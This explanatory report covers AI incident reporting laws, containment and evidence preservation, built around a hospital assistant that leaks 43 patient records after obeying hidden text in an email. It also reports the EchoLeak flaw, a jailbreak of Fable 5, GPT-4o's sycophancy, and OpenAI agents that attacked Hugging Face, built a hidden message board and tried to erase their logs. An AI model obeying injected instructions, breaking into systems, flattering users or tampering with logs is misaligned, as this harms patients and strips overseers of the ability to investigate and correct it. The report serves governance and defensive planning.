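Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of *high-risk* AI systems, which include some medical devices and systems used in hiring, education or credit decisions. (A "provider" in the Act is roughly a supplier, and a "deployer" an organisation that uses the system.) The provider has to report any *serious incident*. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

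- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider may have to report serious damage that its AI system caused only indirectly. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide for companies from the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, gives the example of a person who causes serious damage by acting on an AI system's wrong recommendation.

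The deadlines in the table are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or finds that a link is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not this reporting duty. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates, defers the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. National Law Review lists medical devices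 among these products. Article 73 is in another chapter and kept its date of 2 August 2026. A provider can therefore argue that the duty is in force but applies to nobody yet, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market on the new dates also get a grace period, which generally lasts until their makers change the design significantly.

Companies also have little guidance. The European Commission issued draft guidance and opened a consultation on what counts as a serious incident and how the reporting duty fits with other reporting laws (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one, so companies preparing for 2027 are working from a draft.

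An appointment assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. It would become high-risk if the hospital let it decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

### The largest models

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. In practice, these are the most capable models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The Commission's power to fine these developers began a year later.

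The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for what counts as "undue delay" for the companies that signed it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model contributed to the incident.

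The five-day category matters most for AI agents, but it fits poorly with the Act, whose four outcomes do not mention cyberattacks. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and reads some files but damages nothing, the event fits the Code's list easily but is harder to fit under the Act's definition. Lawyers and advisers already disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to file its report on the July attack on Hugging Face by its agents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Either way, a regulator can rely less on reports that companies file out of caution than on reports that a clear rule requires.

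### California and New York

Both states regulate *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a *critical safety incident* in the same way, as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
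- a *catastrophic risk* comes true, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

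The first three apply only if someone was hurt or the loss was enormous. The fourth requires no harm, and it also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Both states' report forms must include whether the incident involved internal use. These laws can therefore require a report about an unreleased model that briefly misled its developer, but not about a chatbot that leaked a million medical records.

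The California and New York deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and a company that is slow to decide what it has seen can argue that it discovered the incident late. New York's 72 hours also run from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), so a developer can't gain time by delaying its formal finding. A company subject to both laws must report to New York up to 12 days earlier than to California, and may as well send both reports together. New York can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

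Neither law requires the developer to notify its customers. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and New York's office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. A hospital whose supplier builds on a model might never learn that a report was filed about it. The hospital can file its own report, because the portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting* page also accepts reports from the public.

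Congress has set no national deadline for reporting AI incidents. New York's law allows for a future one, as the state office may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted an AI contract clause that included incident reporting, but such a clause binds only companies that sell to the government on those terms.

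### Australia's plan

None of these laws would have required anyone to tell Services Australia about June's break-in at the Medicare statistics portal. The portal held no Europeans' data, and nobody was hurt. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, which is arguable for an unreleased model acting outside the EU, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, rather than writing on 10 September as it did. That report would have gone to Brussels, not to Services Australia.

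On 10 November the Australian government promised mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents" and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the bill should reach parliament next year. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome such a law, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify. According to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, the government also intends to set a deadline for companies to inform affected parties. It has not decided how long companies will have, but those that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

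That protection is sensible, because OpenAI found the break-in in its own logs, and a company that expects to be punished for what it finds has a reason to search less. "Misaligned behaviour" will be much harder to define. A loose definition would cover every time a model ignores an instruction, which happens constantly. The American definition is so narrow that it would have missed the case that prompted the Australian law. Unauthorised access to a computer system by an agent would be a workable starting point, because engineers can observe it without having to establish what the model was trying to do.

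### The same event under different laws

The laws differ most in how they treat events that cause no harm. In the table, the Cyber Resilience Act column applies to a product that the customer installs, the Article 73 column applies to a high-risk system after the new dates, and the Code column applies to a model with systemic risk.

| Event | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice | California and New York |
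| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher shows, with invented patients, that hidden text can extract records | No | No | No | No | No |
| An attacker's email works, but the mail server blocks the records on their way out | Probably not | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| 43 real records reach an outsider | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as a breach of fundamental rights | Perhaps | No |
| Wrong advice from the assistant seriously harms a patient, with no attacker involved | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes | No |
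| An unreleased model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No | No | No | Arguable | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

None of the rules in the table requires a report about the unexploited flaw in the first row, although it is the same flaw as in the next two. Authorities learn of it only after a criminal has used it. Lawmakers chose this because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. But it means that an unexploited flaw reaches people who can act on it only through coordinated disclosure, which is mostly voluntary.

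The second row is a near miss. The Cyber Resilience Act covers it because an attacker used the vulnerability, even though the mail server intervened. The event would rank lowest on the severity scale proposed earlier for the contract, so a contract that ties legal reporting to high severity would leave it out.

### The hospital's week

The timeline covers the hospital and the hospital group. It assumes that the company also supplied the plug-in, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies, and that the laboratory's model has systemic risk.

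| Moment | Duty that starts | Who bears it | Latest time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 8:40: the clerk reads the sent message | Report to the Dutch data-protection authority | Hospital | Friday, 8:40 |
| Tuesday, 8:40 | Tell the 43 patients, since strangers now hold their medical records | Hospital | Without undue delay |
| Tuesday, 10:15: the log search confirms the attack | Early warning to the national security team and ENISA | Software company | Wednesday, 10:15 |
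| Tuesday, 10:15 | Full notification to both | Software company | Friday, 10:15 |
| Tuesday, 10:15 | Tell the hospital group | Software company | Without undue delay; it does so at 10:50 |
| Tuesday, 10:50: the group receives the notice | Report to the data-protection authority | The hospital in the group whose patients these are | Friday, 10:50, on a cautious count |
| Tuesday, 10:50: the laboratory has heard from the software company | Report to the AI Office, if the leak counts as serious | Laboratory | Sunday if it is a cybersecurity breach; otherwise Wednesday two weeks later |
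| Friday, 16:00: the restricted version is available | Final report on the exploited vulnerability | Software company | Friday, two weeks later |

The software company has the shortest deadline, and it falls while its engineers are still working out what happened. The group could argue that its own deadline runs from a later time, because the first notice described only a suspicion and the company confirmed the 61 patients at 17:00. But nobody knows until Thursday at 9:00 which of the three hospitals treats them. If each hospital is a separate controller and all three wait for that answer, the one that treats the patients has barely a day left to report. The GDPR lets a controller report in stages, so all three can file a short provisional report, and two can withdraw theirs on Thursday.

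If the software company had kept quiet until Thursday at 9:00, the group's 72 hours would have ended on Sunday at 9:00, almost two days later. The group would have broken no rule, but the 61 patients would have borne the consequences of the delay. If the laboratory and the software company each take 48 hours to pass the news on, the hospital's 72 hours start only after those four days, and the authority may first hear a full week after the laboratory knew.

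Customers can also be slow to tell suppliers about an incident. The deadlines in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose that in the spring of 2028 a patient dies after an AI system wrongly ranks her as not urgent. The emergency department suspects the system that day but takes eight days to tell the supplier. If the department's knowledge counts, the supplier has two of its ten days left to report. If "where applicable" covers only cases in which the deployer has to report in the provider's place, for example because it can't reach the provider, the supplier has all ten. The wording allows both readings. A supplier should assume that the customer's knowledge counts and require customers to phone on the day they suspect a link, which the Act will demand of deployers of high-risk systems anyway.

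The hospital in the running example would gain little by waiting to report. By Tuesday evening it knows how many patients are affected, what kind of records left its systems and that it has cut off the assistant, which is enough for a first report to the authority. It can add the laboratory's account of the weakened filter when that arrives on Wednesday.

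## Containment: what the supplier and the customer can each do

The assistant will keep obeying hostile emails after reports are filed with authorities, until somebody prevents it. *Containment* is action that stops harm from continuing or spreading before anyone has removed the cause. A *mitigation* makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, and a *fix* removes the flaw as far as testing can show. When the hospital takes the assistant out of its mailbox on Tuesday morning, it contains the incident, because the flaw is unchanged but attackers can no longer reach it by email. When the software company limits replies to patients' own addresses on Friday, it mitigates the flaw, because the assistant still obeys hidden text but can do less with it. A fix would stop the assistant from following instructions in the mail it reads.

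The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, separates containment from "eradication and recovery". It puts stolen keys under both headings, which makes sense because a company revokes a key to shut the thief out and issues a new one to restore the service. Containment can also start without a diagnosis. At 8:40 nobody knows whether the model, the filter or the application is at fault, but the mailbox can still be disconnected.

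### Actions on each side

| Who | Action | What it stops | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Suspend an account | An abuser's access, or one customer's whole service | Everything that account was used for |
| Supplier | Disable a feature or *connector* (a link to another system) | The route by which the harm travels | The work that needed that route |
| Supplier | Tighten a filter | Many attacks of a known kind, rarely all | More refusals of harmless requests |
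| Supplier | Return to an earlier model version | Behaviour that came with the new version | The new version's improvements |
| Supplier | Revoke tokens (digital keys that let one program into another) | Anyone using stolen ones | Every connection that used them, until customers log in again |
| Supplier | Send *indicators of compromise* (traces of an attacker, such as network addresses) | Nothing directly, but customers can check whether the attacker reached them | Customers' time to search their logs |
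| Customer | Disconnect a data source | The assistant's access to those data | Answers that depend on them |
| Customer | Withdraw a permission, such as sending mail | That kind of action | Staff take over the step |
| Customer | Switch to another model | Flaws peculiar to the old one | Testing, and the new model may share the flaw |
| Customer | Return to manual work | Everything the assistant could do | Staff time and slower answers |

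The narrower actions disrupt less, but people can use them only if they know where the problem is and someone has built a separate switch for it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't see why an AI system misbehaved may suspend far more than they need to. The hospital can stop the assistant from sending mail while still letting it read appointments only if the software company made these separate permissions.

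Somebody also needs the authority to act. In a sample division of roles from the Coalition for Secure AI, the person commanding the response is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers are consulted. The chart covers only one organisation, so it doesn't settle who decides when one company owns the model and another is responsible for the patients. Microsoft advises organisations to write decision trees for containment in advance, with explicit conditions for entering and leaving each stage. The conditions for leaving are easy to neglect, and without them a block set up overnight can stay for a year because nobody knows whether it is safe to remove.

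### Hosted, installed and downloaded systems

A supplier has most control over a hosted model, which it can revert, filter or switch off for everyone at once. Customers can't keep using an earlier version unless the supplier still offers it.

When software runs on the customer's own machines, the supplier can publish a corrected version and tell customers which feature to turn off in the meantime, but each customer stays exposed until it acts. Anyscale, for example, could not close the Ray servers that users had left open to the internet, because the servers were on the users' own networks. A supplier keeps some control if the software depends on a service that the supplier runs. The maker of a coding assistant installed on a laptop can stop answering the assistant's requests, although the program stays on the laptop.

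Some developers publish a model's weights as a file that anyone can download (*open weights*). If a serious flaw turns up later, the developer can take down the file, publish a warning and offer a better version. It can't recall copies already downloaded, and it often doesn't know who has them. A licence might forbid further use, but the copies would still work.

If the hospital ran a downloaded model, nobody could change or withdraw it on a Sunday, and the IT staff could go back to an older copy whenever they liked. But they would have no laboratory to tighten a filter or notice the same attack at other hospitals.

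### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets them connect it to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Attackers stole the access tokens for these connections without needing to trick the AI model. Any assistant that works with a company's data, including the hospital's assistant, holds similar tokens.

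Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-sharing site GitHub from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens, according to the supplier's security notices (Clari/Salesloft, *Trust Center*). Google's investigators date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers exported large volumes of data and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

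| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects the problem. With Salesforce it revokes Drift's tokens for Salesforce and asks administrators to log in again. It tells customers who don't connect Drift to Salesforce that they are not affected |
| 27 August | Salesloft says the problem could affect every Drift connection |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. It revokes those tokens and disables the connection |
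| By 31 August | Salesforce disables its connections with Drift, then with all Salesloft products |
| 2 September | Salesloft announces that it will take Drift offline |
| 5 September | Drift goes offline at 6 am Eastern Time |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still to come |

The dates of Salesloft's first two notices come from Sophos' *Advisory* (2025), and the date of the shutdown announcement comes from the news site Salesforce Ben.

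Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day it detected the problem, but this was two days after the last known theft. Revoking the tokens did not disable the keys to other systems that the attackers had found in the stolen data. If a customer's employee had pasted an Amazon Web Services key into a support request, only that customer could find the key and cancel it.

Customers therefore had much of the work to do. Larsen and colleagues advised them to list everything connected to Drift, search the logs of each connected system, look through their Salesforce data for passwords and keys, and replace any they found. Customers who had connected Drift to another company's application with an API key, a fixed secret that they manage themselves, had to revoke the key in that application and enter a new one in Drift.

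Salesloft helped with the search by publishing 20 of the attackers' network addresses and three software signatures. It also gave a list of Drift's own addresses to the companies whose products connect to Drift, and told them to treat any successful connection from another address as suspicious. The list of Drift's addresses is more useful because companies can also use it to detect attackers whose addresses nobody has identified.

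Salesloft announced that it had notified all affected customers, but it did not yet know that other connections were at risk. Elastic, a search software company, had received no notice. It began its own investigation after the public disclosure and found one email account exposed through Drift's email connection. A customer that relied on Salesloft's announcement would have missed this exposure.

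A customer that followed every instruction logged in again on 20 August and replaced its API keys about a week later. It then lost the chat assistant for 11 days, with three days' warning. The security firm Mandiant finished its investigation on 30 September, 41 days after Salesloft's first notice.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

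OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollout that began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

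OpenAI did all this before it understood the cause. Its provisional assessment on 2 May was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to make the model sycophantic. Reverting the update removed the good changes along with the bad effect, and did not change the testing process that had let the update through. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good.

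Users didn't have to install or revoke anything, but in the meantime they could do little to protect themselves except write their own instructions for the model or stop using it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update proactively, so a user who found ChatGPT oddly agreeable on Saturday had no easy way to know that the model had changed. The rollback also couldn't withdraw advice that people had already received. An organisation whose staff relied on ChatGPT that weekend would have had to find and recheck those answers itself.

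### What a cut-off costs, and who may decide on it

Suppose the hospital's assistant sends 300 replies a day and a clerk needs five minutes for each. Switching it off creates 25 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than three full-time clerks. If the software company has 200 such customers and stops the product for all of them, the extra work comes to 5,000 hours a day. The hospital can probably cope with slower answers for a week. But removing a system that alerts doctors to dangerous combinations of medicines could hurt somebody if it is done without notice.

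Salesforce's decision to disconnect all Salesloft products is an example of a broad cut-off. Clari/Salesloft called it a precaution and reported no sign of malicious activity outside Drift. Salespeople could still phone customers and book meetings, but their calls no longer appeared in Salesforce, new records did not transfer, and forecasts were unavailable. Before reconnecting, each customer had to reconcile two sets of data that no longer matched. Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side, so the wider cut-off seems to have prevented little. The decision was still reasonable at the time, because Salesloft had just admitted that the incident was wider than it first said, and Salesforce couldn't inspect Salesloft's systems.

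The main argument for letting a supplier act alone is speed. The hospital's attacker attacked at 23:54, when nobody at the hospital was reading the sent mail. Asking 200 hospitals for permission would take days, some would never reply, and a warning sent that widely could reach the attacker. One customer's refusal can also endanger others if the attacker uses that customer's account to reach them.

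Customers who want notice of a shutdown and a say in it can argue, as they can in disputes over severity, that only they know what depends on the system. A supplier may also prefer a broad shutdown because it limits the supplier's liability while the customer bears the disruption. A customer disputing an unpaid bill may wonder whether security is the real reason for the shutdown.

The customer and supplier can avoid much of this conflict if the customer consents in advance to particular actions. The contract could let the supplier immediately revoke stolen credentials, block an address or disable a single feature, provided that it tells the customer within an hour. These steps are narrow and easy to reverse. Before stopping the whole product, the supplier would have to phone the customer's night contact. If nobody answered within 30 minutes and the incident was at level 1, the supplier could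 go ahead. For systems that doctors depend on, the customer could insist on a reduced mode that keeps working, such as one that displays information but can't send or change anything.

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order, not by its own decision to contain a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June and barred access by foreign nationals. The company complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling the model. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls ended 18 days later, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms. Fable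 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, with access through the large cloud platforms to follow.

The case is therefore not evidence of how suppliers use their own power to suspend a model. It does show that a notice clause can't always give customers warning, because Anthropic had no notice to pass on. Customers needed a replacement they could switch to that evening, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

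Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, Fable 5's users get a notice and an older model answers instead, so a mistaken block somewhat lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't interrupt the service.

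### Support terms and who pays

The contract should state the hours when each side's named contacts answer. If the laboratory's support desk follows San Francisco office hours, it opens at 18:00 Dutch time. Even if the software company promises the hospital 24-hour support, it could spend most of Tuesday waiting for the laboratory.

National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026), a guide for companies that buy AI, recommends agreed response times for incidents and a stated support period for each model version. It notes that a model can be "available" while its answers have got much worse, so a promise of 99.9% availability would not have helped anyone during the GPT-4o episode. For suppliers that fail repeatedly, it suggests *step-in rights*, which let the customer take over specified tasks. It also recommends stating in the contract who pays to notify people after a data breach.

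Under Article 30(2)(f) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier must require the supplier to assist the firm when an incident related to its service occurs, either at no additional cost or at a price agreed beforehand. The incident only has to be related to the service, so a bank can claim help even if its own employee caused the problem. But the provision sets no response time and does not define assistance, so a supplier that answers one email the following week could argue that it has complied.

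When a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30(3) also requires the contract to oblige the supplier to report developments that might materially affect the service, and to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves to another provider or brings the work in-house. Article 28 requires the firm to identify alternatives and have contingency measures ready. As a last resort, supervisors can order firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier, but Article 42 requires the supervisors to consider whether doing so would endanger the firms' own operations. A supplier that shuts off its service on its own initiative has no comparable duty unless the contract creates one.

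The rule has not settled who pays for adding the clause to the contract. In June 2025 a firm complained to the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, that a supplier refused to update their contract unless the firm bought a "regulatory package" costing thousands of euros. The firm was willing to pay an agreed price per incident, but not for the contract terms. EIOPA's *3370* (2025) records that the supervisor declined to answer because the question concerned one firm's situation. *Contractual agreement with ICT service providers* (2025), from the EU's securities markets supervisor, ESMA, records that a question that October about whether suppliers may charge "merely for signing" such terms was also rejected. In the meantime, a small firm that depends on a large supplier has little bargaining power.

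DORA doesn't cover the hospital, but the hospital can copy the clause and fill the gaps in it. The software company would help at no charge if its product, or anything it buys from the laboratory, caused the incident, and at a fixed hourly rate if the hospital caused it. Nobody knows the cause at the start, so work has to begin at once and the parties settle the bill afterwards.

### Dividing the work on Tuesday

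| Time | Who | Containment action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 8:50 | Hospital | Withdraws the assistant's access to the mailbox and patient records; clerks answer mail by hand |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Hospital | Phones the software company's duty number |
| Tuesday, 10:40 | Software company | Stops the assistant from sending mail for the hospital group |
| Tuesday, 11:30 | Software company | Does the same for every other customer; the assistant still drafts replies, and clerks send them |
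| Tuesday afternoon | Hospital and software company | Replace the tokens with which the assistant reached the mailbox and records |
| Wednesday | Laboratory | Restores the filter that it had weakened on Sunday, for all its customers |

The hospital can act within ten minutes because it needs nobody's permission, but it can protect only its own patients. The group's account stays open for nearly two more hours, and only the software company knows the group is at risk, so the hospital should phone the company before investigating further.

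IT staff should disable the assistant's account instead of deleting it, because deletion may destroy logs that the investigation needs. They should also search for passwords in anything the attacker could have read, as Drift's customers had to do. Patients sometimes email their medical portal login details, which only the hospital can reset.

Clerks who send hundreds of messages a day may not read the drafts. Until Friday's version restricts the recipients, the software company should therefore make the draft screen reject any address that is not in the patient's file.

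The laboratory could stop everything at once on Tuesday by cutting off the software company, but that would be the wrong choice because the software company is responding and can make a narrower shutdown itself. If the software company did not respond while records kept leaking, the laboratory would have good reason to cut it off, and the contract should give it the right to do so.

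## Evidence: what to keep, for how long, and who may see it

When the hospital withdraws the assistant's access at 8:50 on Tuesday, it also erases the list of what the assistant was allowed to open on Monday night. Copying the list first would take a minute, but somebody has to remember to do it.

*Evidence preservation* means keeping selected material unaltered once someone suspects an incident, with a record of everyone who has handled it. *Routine logging* is the automatic recording of ordinary operations for billing, repairs and security. Companies usually delete these logs on a schedule. Preservation often starts from routine logs, but somebody has to stop the scheduled deletion and copy the logs to a place where nobody can change them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the normal method for fixed files such as a model's weights. An investigator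 computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, stores the file where nobody can overwrite it, and logs every transfer in a record called the *chain of custody*.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a paper by the makers of a recording tool for AI agents, explains why logs need protection: "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." "Anyone" includes the agent itself. Autonomys, a company with its own product to sell, quotes OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, which says the models "sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs". The hospital's clerk noticed the leak only because the message was still in the sent mail. If the assistant has permission to delete mail, the next attacker can tell it to delete both the email and the reply. The hospital therefore needs the mail server's own log, which the assistant can't reach, and the software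 company should write its logs to storage for which the assistant has no key.

### What an AI incident needs

Ordinary forensics would show that a program with a valid login read 43 records and sent a message from the hospital's own address, which would look like the assistant's normal work. To find out why the assistant did this, investigators need to know what input the model received.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of such incidents into three kinds. *System factors* are choices in training and design, such as a product that never checks the recipient. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a hostile email. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in how the agent handled its task, such as treating a stranger's text as an instruction. They use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and make no claim about a human-like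 mind. They then match each kind of cause to the information that could confirm it. The table applies their list to the hospital, lists filter decisions and permissions explicitly, and puts the information that disappears soonest at the top.

| Item | What it can settle | Who holds it | When it can disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning traces, the notes some models write while working out an answer | Whether the model noticed that the instruction came from a stranger | Laboratory; the software company may get a summary or nothing | At once, unless the laboratory stores them |
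| Permissions at the time | Why the assistant could open 43 records and write to any address | Hospital, for the mailbox and records; software company, for its product | Tuesday, 8:50 |
| Retrieved documents | What the model read besides the email | Hospital, in its live records; software company, as a copy of what it sent to the model | Tuesday morning in the live records, as clerks move appointments |
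| Filter decisions | Whether a filter checked the email, and with what result | Laboratory, and the software company if it runs a filter | Wednesday, when the laboratory changes its filter back |
| Model version and settings | Whether a replay tests the same system | Software company knows what it asked for; laboratory knows what ran | The laboratory's next change |
| System prompt | Whether the model had instructions to treat mail as information only | Software company | The next edit, if it keeps no old versions |
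| Tool calls and their results | What the assistant did, in order | Software company | When its logs expire |
| The original email | The attack itself | Hospital | When anyone clears out the mailbox |

Reasoning traces are the first evidence to disappear and among the most useful. Only a few items in Ezell and colleagues' table bear on all three kinds of cause, including reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and simple details such as times and identifiers. A reasoning trace is only a clue, though, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it arrived at its answer.

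Ezell and colleagues investigated EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft rated 9.3 for severity, working from public advisories. They could establish that Copilot's filters had missed a hostile email, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden text as foreign or had recognised it and complied anyway. Those two explanations call for different repairs. To choose between them, and to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, they wanted the logs, the reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

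Some products never record what investigators need. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found records in the agent's files that paired every tool call with its result. For another system in the study's comparison, examiners had recovered no structured record of tool calls. Before buying, a customer can check what a product records by asking the supplier for the complete log of one test conversation.

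Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. In February 2026, OpenAI tried to restore missing audit-log entries dating back to November 2025. It had split one large program into smaller ones, and one of them had the wrong setting for publishing log entries. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It learnt of the gap from a customer. The hospital could guard against this by comparing the number of replies the assistant sends with the number in the log. If the assistant sends about 300 replies a day and the log lists 12, somebody should phone the software company.

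Even with complete records, investigators have no settled method for finding the cause of an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), this kind of analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety. That is a reason to keep more evidence than seems necessary now, since later methods may use material that nobody can interpret today.

### Stopping the harm without destroying the record

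OpenAI's engineers lost evidence by rebuilding a service in early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in training had turned an internal store of software components into a message board. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agents' activity crashed the store, and rebuilding it wiped the board. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but that the leaders handling the response on 5 July did not know the board existed. They therefore did not know to preserve it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity.

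Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act deals with part of this problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not carry out any investigation that involves "altering the AI system concerned in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation" of the causes. This rule restricts only investigations, so a supplier that switches off a dangerous triage tool to protect patients does not obviously breach it. The provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission, but it must inform them "of such action", so a report of a patient's death alone doesn't cover a later decision to retrain the model.

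Some actions both contain harm and affect the evidence. Returning a hosted model to last month's version, for example, contains the harm but takes away the version that investigators will want to examine. A careful supplier would save the current version, email the authority and then roll back. If people are in danger during the ten minutes it takes to send the email, the supplier should roll back first, since nothing in the paragraph requires it to let the harm continue.

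The hospital's assistant is probably not high-risk, so no such rule applies to anyone on Tuesday. The parties can still preserve evidence alongside the containment steps they take anyway.

| Time | Who | What to save | Before doing what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 8:45 | Hospital | A screenshot of the assistant's permissions | Withdrawing them at 8:50 |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Hospital | Asks the software company, in the same phone call, to stop deleting logs | |
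| Tuesday, 9:10 | Hospital | The email and the sent message, as files with their hashes, outside the mailbox | Anyone tidying the mailbox |
| Tuesday, 10:30 | Software company | The running code, the system prompt and any open sessions | Stopping the assistant from sending at 10:40 |
| Tuesday, 10:45 | Software company | Asks the laboratory to keep everything it holds on the requests concerned | |
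| Tuesday afternoon | Hospital and software company | Which tokens were in use, and when each last worked | Replacing them |
| Wednesday | Laboratory | The weakened filter and its decisions on the two emails | Restoring the old filter |

The general rule behind the table is to contain an incident with the least destructive step that works, and to copy whatever that step will erase first if copying takes only minutes. Pausing a program is better than ending it, because a running agent holds working notes that are lost when the program ends. If only a destructive step will stop the harm, the team should take it and record what was lost so that investigators can allow for the gap.

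Once the copies exist, engineers should experiment only on them. An engineer who edits the live system prompt to see whether the attack still works changes the evidence and exposes other patients to a test.

### When there is nothing to keep

Some customers have asked their supplier for zero data retention, and hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it. A supplier can't leak a patient's email that it never stored, and a court can't order the supplier to hand it over.

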